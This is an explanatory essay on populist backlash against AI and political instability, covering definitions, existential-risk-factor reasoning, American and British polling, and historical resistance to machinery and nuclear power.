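# Populist backlash and political instability in the transition to advanced AI

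## What are backlash, populism and risk factors?

A backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is organised public resistance to the building or use of AI systems. In the United States, people have objected to lost jobs, rising electricity bills and data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run the systems. Some researchers expect AI to become far more capable within years, and they think how governments act in that period will help decide whether the change goes well. A backlash could push a government into useful rules or bad ones, or help topple a government that was coping with the change.

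The debate over which of these is more likely uses terms from two fields that rarely overlap. "Populism" and "backlash" come from political science, and "risk factor" comes from the study of threats to human survival.

### The technology and its pace

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The economist Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses a stricter definition that requires human-level ability across every cognitive task. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Korinek reported in September 2024 that the compute behind cutting-edge systems had doubled about every six months for a decade, a fourfold rise each year. Better algorithms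 multiplied the yearly gain by roughly 2.5, so "effective compute" was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow ten-thousandfold within one four-year presidential term, although ten times more compute does not make a system ten times more able. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved earlier. In the 2010s the median AI researcher expected it in the second half of this century. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, gave 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and in early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave about five.

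### Populism

Political scientists mostly use "populist" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means someone crude, emotional or too eager to please voters. They already have words for those faults, such as demagogy and opportunism. In his 2019 lecture *Populism in Europe*, the political scientist Cas Mudde restated an influential definition of populism as an ideology that splits society into two uniform and hostile camps, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. He calls the ideology "thin-centred" because it settles so little by itself that a populist has to borrow from socialism, nationalism or some other creed to have a view on taxes or AI.

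Under this definition, populists see their opponents as wicked, not merely mistaken, so they regard compromise with them as corrupting. This matters for technology policy because most legislation consists of compromises. But populists don't necessarily despise experts. Mudde gives the example of the Social Credit movement in Canada, which wanted the people to set the broad aims and experts to design the means. Engineers could therefore draft an AI law that is still populist.

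Jan-Werner Müller (2017), in *What Is Populism*, defines populism more narrowly. He argues that populists claim that they alone represent the people, and that because this claim is moral, counting supporters can't refute it. He cites the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who told his Turkish critics, "We are the people. Who are you?" If a union leader accuses AI executives of enriching themselves at workers' expense, and treats the workers as a single virtuous people and the executives as a corrupt elite, she meets Mudde's definition or comes close. She doesn't meet Müller's as long as she accepts that her opponents also speak for part of the public. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser also describe a looser usage, which they trace to the media and to communication studies, where populism means a political style marked by bad manners, inappropriate clothes and attention-seeking. Under that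 usage, almost any politician who is rude about a technology company would count as a populist.

For AI, populism is most usefully defined as politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt or self-serving elite. Much opposition to AI is not populist in this sense, for example when a county refuses a data centre because of its water supply.

### Backlash, instability and dysfunction

A backlash is a strong, organised reaction that tries to stop or reverse a change already under way. In *Conceptualising backlash politics* (2020), Alter and Zürn give a more exact definition that requires three elements: the aim of returning to an earlier social condition, goals or tactics that break with the normal conventions of politics, and enough prominence to have entered mainstream debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals, taboo-breaking and the reshaping of institutions often accompany a backlash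 and accelerate it. The movement may then fade, become a lasting division between voters, or succeed in returning society to the earlier condition. Zürn and Alter's concluding article, *Theorizing Backlash Politics* (2020), treats backlash as a distinct branch of contentious politics. Johanna Speyer, in *Backlash*, describes the definition as still contested.

By this stricter test, opposition to AI looks mixed. Some opponents want to return to an earlier condition, such as a town without a data centre or an office without chatbots. Others want an arrangement that has never existed, such as government testing of every frontier model before release, and that aim is not retrograde. Tactics also vary, and some, such as speaking at a planning meeting, are ordinary politics. Press reports of an "AI backlash" usually group all these people together, which makes the backlash look larger and more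 backward-looking than it is.

Political instability means abrupt or violent changes of government, policy or public order, or a serious prospect of them. Political dysfunction is a government's inability to pass, keep or enforce rules, even where most people want them. Populism is a way of seeing politics, backlash is something people do, and instability and dysfunction are conditions a country is in. Any of them can occur alone. A populist party may govern calmly for a decade. A legislature may be deadlocked for just as long while there is little unrest and elections are held on schedule, which is dysfunction without instability. A medical association that fights diagnostic software is mounting a backlash, but it is elitist rather than populist.

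They also reinforce one another, and AI could start the process. Korinek expects that if AGI displaced workers on a large scale, many people would lose both income and a source of purpose. He notes that severe economic displacement has often led to unrest and to populist or authoritarian movements. He adds that technology may change faster than institutions can adapt, which would erode trust in democracy. In his fastest scenario, machines can do all human work within five years, and wages begin to collapse in the third year. That speed is an assumption of the model, not a forecast, but it would leave a legislature very little time to respond.

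### How to measure a risk factor

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, set out the idea of an existential risk factor in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious example, but he also includes a collapse without recovery and a permanent global tyranny. A risk factor is a condition that makes such a catastrophe more likely. Ord took the approach from public health, where researchers ask, for example, how much illness of all kinds would disappear if nobody smoked.

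His measure compares two probabilities. One is the total risk over some period with the factor at its present level. The other is the total risk with the factor at the lowest level that anyone could feasibly bring it to. Writing X for the catastrophe and f for the level of the factor, the factor's contribution is

$$P(X \mid f = f_{\text{now}}) - P(X \mid f = f_{\text{min}}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe from all causes is 10% now and would be 8% if politics were stable. Political instability then contributes 2 percentage points, a fifth of the total. Ord has roughly estimated the contribution of a different factor, war between great powers. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that ruling out such a war would remove perhaps one-tenth of the coming century's risk. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war would account for about 1.7 percentage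 points.

The measure has limitations that matter when the factor is political. Contributions overlap (an unstable great power is also more likely to start a war), so adding up the separate figures counts some of the risk twice. The measure also covers only the change from the present to the feasible minimum. If a wave of unrest would raise the risk from 10% to 13%, the calculation would leave out those 3 points, although they are exactly what someone who fears a future backlash is worried about. And the lower figure describes a world that nobody has observed, so it will always be a matter of judgement.

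Ord thought domestic politics could contribute to risk in this way in at least one case. In the same conversation with Fitch, he named mass unemployment from AI as a possible risk factor, because distressed nations might consider radical policies and opportunistic politicians might demand them. He had in mind the communist and totalitarian experiments of the twentieth century, and worried that such pressures would leave humanity less able to deal with other dangers.

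Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the idea to AI that already existed and described effects that do not require AGI. They argue that the software that selects what people see on social media tends to reward anger and brevity, so the public becomes more polarised and less well informed. Polarised voters elect representatives who will not compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws on pressing problems, including existential risks. A badly informed public is also an easier target for disinformation, which erodes trust in democratic institutions and weakens their response to a crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that AI companies' growing power could hamper political decisions through corporate lobbying.

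Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's position paper does not estimate the size of any effect, and they call comparisons between the causes and risks in its diagram "speculative at best". Each link is believable, but an argument that depends on several believable links can still be weak. The polarisation link may also fit AI policy less well than climate policy, because opposition to AI has so far cut across the American parties. The argument about distrust seems to transfer better, because a government that few people trust will struggle to enforce rules on AI or anything else, whichever party wrote them.

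### No rules, the wrong rules, or rules that do not last

For advanced AI, the damage from bad politics would take one of three forms. The simplest is a lack of rules, in which most voters want frontier models tested but a bill to require it dies in committee each year.

A government may instead pass rules that target the wrong thing. For example, a state might impose a moratorium (a legal halt, usually temporary) on building data centres. This may well protect the state's power grid, which is a good reason for a moratorium, but it doesn't affect how a developer tests its models if the developer can train them in the next state.

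Even sound rules may not last. Rebecca Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, notes that Donald Trump rolled back the Biden administration's AI safety rules on his first day back in office in January 2025. A national government can also undo local rules through preemption, which means overriding or forbidding state laws on the same subject. Trump's executive order of December 2025 moved in that direction by threatening to deny federal funds to states with AI laws that his administration considered too onerous. Companies that expect a rule to disappear after the next election have less reason to build an expensive safety department to comply with it, so the rule does less even while it is in force.

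Public anger would not affect all of these in the same way. It raises an issue's salience, meaning how much the issue matters to voters, whatever their opinion on it, and this can break a deadlock. So a backlash might produce rules where there are none. But people tend to direct their anger at what they can see, and a data centre is much easier to see than a training run, so the new rules could easily be aimed at the wrong target. If one party then adopts the cause as its own, the other party also has a reason to repeal the rules.

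### Public pressure as protection

The opposite of an existential risk factor is an existential security factor, which the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* entry defines as one that lowers the probability of catastrophe. (The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that took up extinction risk early.) Public pressure on AI companies may be a security factor.

Ord gave Fitch a reason to think so, though he was not talking about protest. He said that societies usually learn by trial and error, and find the will to change once people can see how bad things have become. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so the will to prevent one has to exist beforehand. A public already alarmed about AI, for whatever mixture of reasons, could supply some of that will.

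Ord's measure can capture this if f stands for public opposition rather than instability. If risk is 10% today and would be 11% with an entirely indifferent public, opposition lowers risk by 1 percentage point. Instability could still raise it by 2 points in the same country in the same year. People who call "the backlash" a danger often treat opposition and instability as one quantity, but a government can face strong public opposition and still be stable.

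### From forum posts to foreign policy

Specialists were the first to worry that politics might spoil the arrival of advanced AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented their paper at an academic conference on AI ethics in August 2022. In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued on the EA Forum that a moral backlash would slow AGI down, which he welcomed. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has since been more doubtful that popular anger would improve safety. Economists had taken up the subject by September 2024, when Korinek listed social and political stability among eight policy challenges in a paper for a conference of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the International Monetary Fund. The subject appeared in *Time* in February 2026. Lissner, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had gathered more than 300 Americans in late 2025 to ask about their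 country's role in the world, and found that they wanted to talk about AI. She expected the issue to intensify with the November 2026 elections and to decide the 2028 presidential race. Earlier writers feared for humanity's future or for democracy, whereas Lissner worries that a populist backlash "could derail America's AI ambitions", which some of those most worried about AGI would consider a gain in safety.

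## What does the public think of AI?

More Americans are worried than excited about AI, and the worried group has been about half the country since 2023. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked a standing panel of adults nearly the same question six times since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results.

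| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small differences among the last four rows could easily be noise. Nearly all of the change came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old. Over those months, concern rose by 14 points, while the group that felt both equally shrank by ten points and the excited group by five, so most of the newly concerned had probably been ambivalent before. A change of wording doesn't explain the jump. In 2021 Pew defined AI for respondents and referred to "computer programs", but it had dropped this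 by December 2022, when concern was still at 38%.

Worry about AI is still rising among adults under 30, while among people over 30 it rose mainly in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Tynes reports in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* that 31% of under-30s were worried in 2021, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026.

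Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed a different sample of 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Two-thirds (67%) had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

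### How wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who are "against AI" depends on the question. In 2026, 52% said they were "more concerned than excited" about it, but someone who likes using a chatbot for her emails and worries about her son's homework could truthfully give that answer. When Pew asked in February how AI would affect society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mix. Asked about the effect on themselves, only 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

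British figures vary even more. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, found that 69% of UK adults were more concerned than excited about advances in AI over the next few years, and 19% were more excited. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) reports that 45% see AI as a risk to British society and 16% as an opportunity. Stone's 69% and Pew's 52% don't show that Britons are more worried than Americans, because Pew offered the answer "equally both", which 37% of Americans chose, and Stone did not. Among only those who took a side, 85% of Americans and 78% of Britons were more concerned, but these figures aren't properly comparable either, because Pew asked about AI in daily life and Stone asked about future advances.

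Questions about regulation have a similar problem. Stone asked people to choose between "strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure" and trusting companies to innovate responsibly without more rules. 85% chose laws and 10% chose trusting companies, but there was no option for people who wanted only modest rules. Stone argues that the wording doesn't explain the result, since surveys with other wordings also found large and growing majorities. He is surely right that most people support regulation, but the size of the majority is less certain. *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*, by the British social research institute NatCen, puts support for laws regulating AI at 72%.

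Public opinion also depends on what AI is used for. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that Americans were most willing to let AI translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims. When asked about AI in diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% were comfortable. For most tasks, people wanted a human to check the result.

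### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public is. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post about populism and AI, cites a Pew survey of both groups in which 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. In the same survey, 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. (The 11% matches Pew's August 2024 wave, so the comparison probably dates from about then.) The two groups were partly answering about different lives, so the gap doesn't have to reflect a difference in knowledge. A machine-learning engineer has good reason to expect to gain from AI and a call-centre worker may have good reason not to, so both could be right.

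Comparing experts with the public is fairer when both groups rate the same events. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 experts and 400 registered American voters to rate how likely and how damaging 18 possible harms would be. The voters thought the harms more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and were keener to slow AI down. But the two groups ranked the harms similarly. Both thought existential catastrophes less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much worse if they happened.

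Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. They emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, so the expert sample may also over-represent researchers with strong views on risk.

### Six British "mindsets"

Stone used a survey to try to identify groups that worry about AI for different reasons, which averages hide. The label "Alarmed Populists" comes from this survey. Diffusion, which Stone runs, designed the study with the firm CPS Insights. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025, and Stone later held five focus groups. He writes that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced it. The web page for Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* lists the Minderoo Foundation as a partner. Stone also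 advises politicians and campaigners on how to win support for regulation, so his interpretations need more caution than his figures.

He found the groups by latent class analysis. This method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, and that people within a group answer each question with the same probabilities, independently of their other answers. If group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, the probability that a random person gives a particular set of answers $y_1, \dots, y_J$ is

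$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid k).$$

A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that best fit the survey answers, then estimates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group. Stone's groups are based on how concerned or excited people are, whom they trust, how fast they think AI is moving and who they think will gain. Someone who fears AI, thinks it is moving too fast and has no faith in the government to control it would very probably be classed as an Alarmed Populist. The analyst chooses the number of groups, $K$, by comparing several options, partly on statistical fit and partly on whether the groups make sense, and then names the groups. Another analyst might reasonably have chosen five or seven groups.

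| Group | Share of adults | More concerned | More excited | Prefer strong laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 5% | 90% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | under 1% | 96% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 6% | 94% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 58% | 69% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 42% | 74% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 14% | 73% |

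Stone sorted people partly by how concerned they were, so it is unsurprising that 97% of Alarmed Populists are concerned. Voting intentions are more informative because he did not sort by them, and they show that people worried about AI in Britain are spread across parties. Alarmed Populists split between the left-wing Greens (28%) and the right-wing populist party Reform UK (25%). Among Pragmatic Sceptics, the most middle-class group, 40% intended to vote Green. Among Disengaged Traditionalists, two-thirds of whom are over 55, 40% intended to vote Reform.

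The word "populist" fits this group only loosely. Across the whole sample, 68% said AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", and 10% said working or middle-class people. This is a prediction about who will gain financially, and people who aren't populists could share it. Populism in Mudde's sense also requires a belief in a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. Some focus group members came closer to that view, such as a retired man who said that "the 1% control the 99%".

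### What people object to

Jobs come up in nearly every survey. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs. In Britain, 74% told Stone that AI would reduce the number of jobs. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais 2026) reports on an April 2026 King's College London survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public, in which seven in ten worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses. People mostly worry about other people's jobs, or at least about low-paid ones. In Stone's survey, 55% were very or extremely concerned about AI replacing low-paid jobs, compared with 26% for high-paid jobs.

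When Stone asked about 14 specific effects of AI, faked photographs and videos, rather than jobs, caused the most concern, with 77% very or extremely concerned. Loss of privacy (64%) and threats to children's safety (58%) came next. Higher energy or water bills, a common complaint against American data centres, came eleventh at 47%.

Americans are more likely to say that chatbots help their own creativity (21%) than that they hurt it (11%). But when Stone had people rate five political messages on a 0-to-100 slider as they listened, the one that called for protecting British creators' copyright scored highest. Objections to AI in creative work may therefore have more to do with artists' pay than with people's own creativity.

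Some people fear that AI will cause extinction, but this fear rarely moves them to act. About a third of Stone's respondents were extremely concerned that AI might take control of nuclear weapons, though they thought this less likely than the loss of privacy or of low-paid jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the most mobilising, and messages about existential risk were the least mobilising in every demographic group.

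### Who objects

Americans' general worry about AI is less partisan than it used to be. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

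Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the pattern in 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats in February 2026. The White House changed hands in between, so many people were probably judging the president more than any AI policy. Republicans and Democrats distrusted companies on AI about equally in 2024, but 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans do now. Opposition to AI currently crosses party lines, but these differences in trust could make it partisan even if both sides remain equally worried about the technology.

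In Britain, 74% of women and 64% of men are more concerned than excited about AI. The gap between them on specific risks is widest for children's safety, at 14 points. NatCen found that people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds trust AI less and more often think it reinforces inequality. Graduates are more likely than people who left school early to be excited (25% against 15%), but 63% of graduates are still concerned. Black, Asian and other ethnic-minority Britons are more likely than white Britons to be excited about AI (30% against 17%) and to trust the government with it.

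In Britain, concern about AI is highest among over-55s, at 78%. But in America, under-30s are now about as concerned as most older groups, and they are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society.

### Is it only a vocal minority?

People's behaviour suggests less hostility to AI than their survey answers do, which is one reason to discount those answers. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 49% in February 2026. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that more than half of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous year. The hostility may come from a vocal minority, while everyone else uses AI without complaint.

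Surveys of representative samples find that only a small minority of people are excited about AI, which suggests that concern isn't limited to those who turn up at meetings. Concern also hasn't fallen as use has spread, as it should have if using the tools calmed people down. In America, use rose by 16 points in under two years while concern went from 51% to 52%. Concern rose most among the young, who use the tools most.

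Users are more positive than non-users on average. Stone found that 31% of users were excited, against 11% of people who had never used AI, though some of that gap must be because enthusiasts try things first. But two of his groups are about equally concerned despite very different rates of use. Among the Pragmatic Sceptics, 82% have used AI and 81% are concerned, while among the Disengaged Traditionalists, only 31% have used it and 83% are concerned. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher quoted in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, says that even the heaviest users are ambivalent.

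The sceptics are right that being concerned about AI isn't the same as wanting to stop it. Many people hold both favourable and unfavourable views of AI, and few would march against it.

### Do the companies' warnings cause the fear?

Public fear of AI may also be real but manufactured. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) calls much of the anxiety a moral panic, a term from sociology for public outrage that far exceeds the actual harm. In a classic moral panic, newspapers and politicians exaggerate the threat from a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI comes from the heads of the companies that build it. In their view, warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power, so protesters who denounce "AI" help to sell it. Talk of a single runaway "AI" also draws attention away from the particular firms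 and systems that do harm today.

Company warnings of catastrophe don't seem to be the main cause of public concern about AI. Messages about extinction moved people least in the message test, and the leading worries in Britain are faked images and privacy. The timing of the rise in concern doesn't identify its cause. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was still spreading when researchers and executives signed widely reported warnings about AI in 2023, so either could have caused the jump. Company statements about work may have had more effect than those about extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix note that chief executives have promised an "economy of leisure", which people who need a wage could easily hear as a warning of unemployment.

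"Panic" also implies that the fear is out of proportion, yet Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe the underlying social anxieties as "genuine and justified". Their point about vagueness is stronger, and the healthcare answers support it. With their warnings, the companies may also have given their opponents an argument, whether or not they created the fear. *Artificial Debates* observes that if AI endangers jobs and perhaps humanity, a populist can ask why anyone is building it.

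### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). The Tony Blair Institute reports that 76% of people in India, 68% in China and 79% in Nigeria trust AI, while trust is low in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. It attributes the difference to governments and others presenting AI as a source of growth in the first three countries and as a threat to jobs in the other four.

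That may be part of the explanation, but the institute wants governments to adopt AI quickly, so it has an interest in describing the problem as one that better presentation could solve. People in fast-growing economies may have seen new technology do more for their incomes. International polls also often over-represent city-dwellers and internet users in poorer countries, and even in Britain 30% of people in large urban areas are excited about AI, against 14% in rural ones. People can also trust AI and still be concerned about it. But differences in method probably don't explain all of a gap this wide, so Chinese developers may face less pressure from their own public than American ones do.

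### How much people care

A poll about AI prompts people to think about AI, so pollsters measure salience by asking them to name the most important issues facing the country before anyone has mentioned the subject. By that standard, worry about AI was widespread but had low salience in Britain when Stone did his research. He concedes that it "does not register as a standalone priority", though he argues that people encounter it through issues they do care about, such as jobs, health care and the cost of living.

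He also found that voters who were leaving the governing Labour Party were more worried about AI than those who stayed. Among loyal voters, 58% were concerned, compared with 74% of those who had switched to Reform and 79% of those who had switched to the Greens. The worry may be a result of their disaffection rather than a cause of it, since people who have lost faith in the government are likely to doubt that it can handle AI.

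*Artificial Debates* claims that Alarmed Populists and Disengaged Traditionalists, who together make up about 44% of British adults, would mobilise at once if they had a political "vehicle". This seems wrong for the Traditionalists, because very few of them think about AI at all, and Stone expects them to engage only when it affects their daily lives. The claim fits the Alarmed Populists better, since 57% of them had signed a petition of some kind in the past year.

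AI appears to be becoming a more important issue to the public. Among Britons who are more concerned than excited about AI, 55% are "much more" concerned, while only 32% of those who are more excited than concerned are "much more" excited. A London protest in February 2026 drew hundreds of people, up from a few dozen at the same organisers' protest a year earlier. In the United States, people can now vote against data centres near them.

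## What happened when people resisted earlier technologies?

English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century mostly lost, while opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops in the late twentieth century got much of what they wanted. The later movements may be a better guide to resistance to AI, because today's critics can vote and many of them worry about safety or their surroundings as well as jobs. People who dismiss these critics as "Luddites" are comparing them to the machine-breakers.

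### The Luddites, 1811–1816

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who attacked machinery in the name of a probably mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-powered knitting frames. They objected to employers who made cheap stockings by cutting up wide sheets of knitted cloth, or who hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship. They did not object to the frame itself, which their trade had used for two centuries, and they often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced a more direct threat, because a shearing frame could do the work of several men.

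A few men with hammers could wreck a knitting frame in minutes, and the Nottinghamshire knitters destroyed roughly 1,000 in the first year. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, so workers used the threat of damage to push up pay, and some employers paid more for a while.

The government sent as many as 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Lawful methods worked no better. The knitters petitioned for a bill to regulate their trade, but the Commons passed a weakened version and the Lords rejected it. The croppers had lost their legal protection in 1809, when Parliament repealed the old woollen statutes, including a Tudor ban on one of the machines they feared.

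The machines then spread quickly. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites figures showing that the number of mechanically worked shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then about a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work and more than 40% had only part-time work. Where attacks did drive machines out, manufacturers used them elsewhere. After Luddites smashed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough in 1816, he made his lace in Devon instead.

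### Captain Swing, 1830–1832

The next big wave of machine-breaking came from farm labourers and village craftsmen. They took their name from "Captain Swing", the signature on threatening letters to farmers. They mainly attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Labourers had always threshed by hand with a flail, and this work supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

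The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Historians had proposed many causes besides threshing machines, including a poor harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the machines mattered. They identified machines from agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

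This comparison alone doesn't show that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. Some unmeasured local hardship may also have been linked to both machines and riots.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils, because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with more clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason that had nothing to do with how angry the labourers were. If clay parishes also had fewer riots, and the soil affected riots only through the machines, then dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of a machine. Going from a parish with no heavy soil to one with nothing else, they found 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots:

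$$\frac{-0.218}{-0.034} \approx 6.4 \text{ riots per recorded machine}$$

The average parish had only 0.31 riots, so 6.4 looks far too large. The likeliest reason is that the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, the true figure would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine, which is still a big effect. (A simple regression, without the soil, gives just under 0.4 per recorded machine.)

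The method also assumes that soil affected unrest only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth checked that clay parishes resembled the rest in poor relief, population density and the mix of occupations, and that soil didn't predict riots before 1830. The check on earlier riots is limited because they found fewer than 700 incidents in the seven decades before Swing. Wheat farms may also have differed from other grain farms in ways that Caprettini and Voth couldn't measure. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain unless the machines played a large role.

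In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where labourers could leave for other work, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Both findings are correlations and don't use the soil method. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a society needs a welfare system that shares the gains.

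The army put down the rising, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out only 19 of them and transported around 500 people to Australia. Local officials were less united than they had been against the Luddites. Some Norfolk magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary rebuked them.

The Swing riots may have achieved more than the Luddites did. According to the abstract of an earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. Caprettini and Voth left this out of their summary of the published results, so it needs more caution than the rest. They credit the riots with helping to bring about political reform. But the Reform Act of 1832 did not give farm labourers the vote, which they got only in 1884, and in 1834 Parliament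 made poor relief harsher.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents, radioactive waste and sometimes the link to nuclear weapons. Most did not stand to lose a job to a reactor, but many lived near a proposed plant. A reactor takes years to build and needs dozens of permits, so opponents had many chances to obstruct one. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the building site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Lawsuits and hearings probably mattered more than occupations, because they could delay construction, and a utility that has borrowed billions of dollars pays interest for every month of delay.

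Local government could be decisive, as it was in the closure of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators required an evacuation plan for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in one. The utility finished the plant at a cost of about $6 billion, never sold commercial power from it, and agreed in 1989 to close it.

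States also found a way around preemption. Federal law let only the national government regulate radiation safety, so California couldn't ban reactors as dangerous. In 1976 it instead halted new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, arguing that without one they were a bad investment. The Supreme Court accepted this economic argument in 1983.

Anti-nuclear protests were only part of the reason American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. Dozens of those cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew more slowly than forecasters expected and interest rates rose, so the industry was already in financial trouble. Protesters also rarely closed plants that were running, and the country still had more than 100 reactors in 1990.

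### Nuclear power in Germany

German opponents of nuclear power went further and got the whole industry closed. In 1975 thousands of people, among them local winegrowers, occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the utility never built it. Anti-nuclear campaigners helped found the Green party. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout over much of Germany and widened the opposition. After the Greens entered government with the Social Democrats in 1998, the coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by about 2022.

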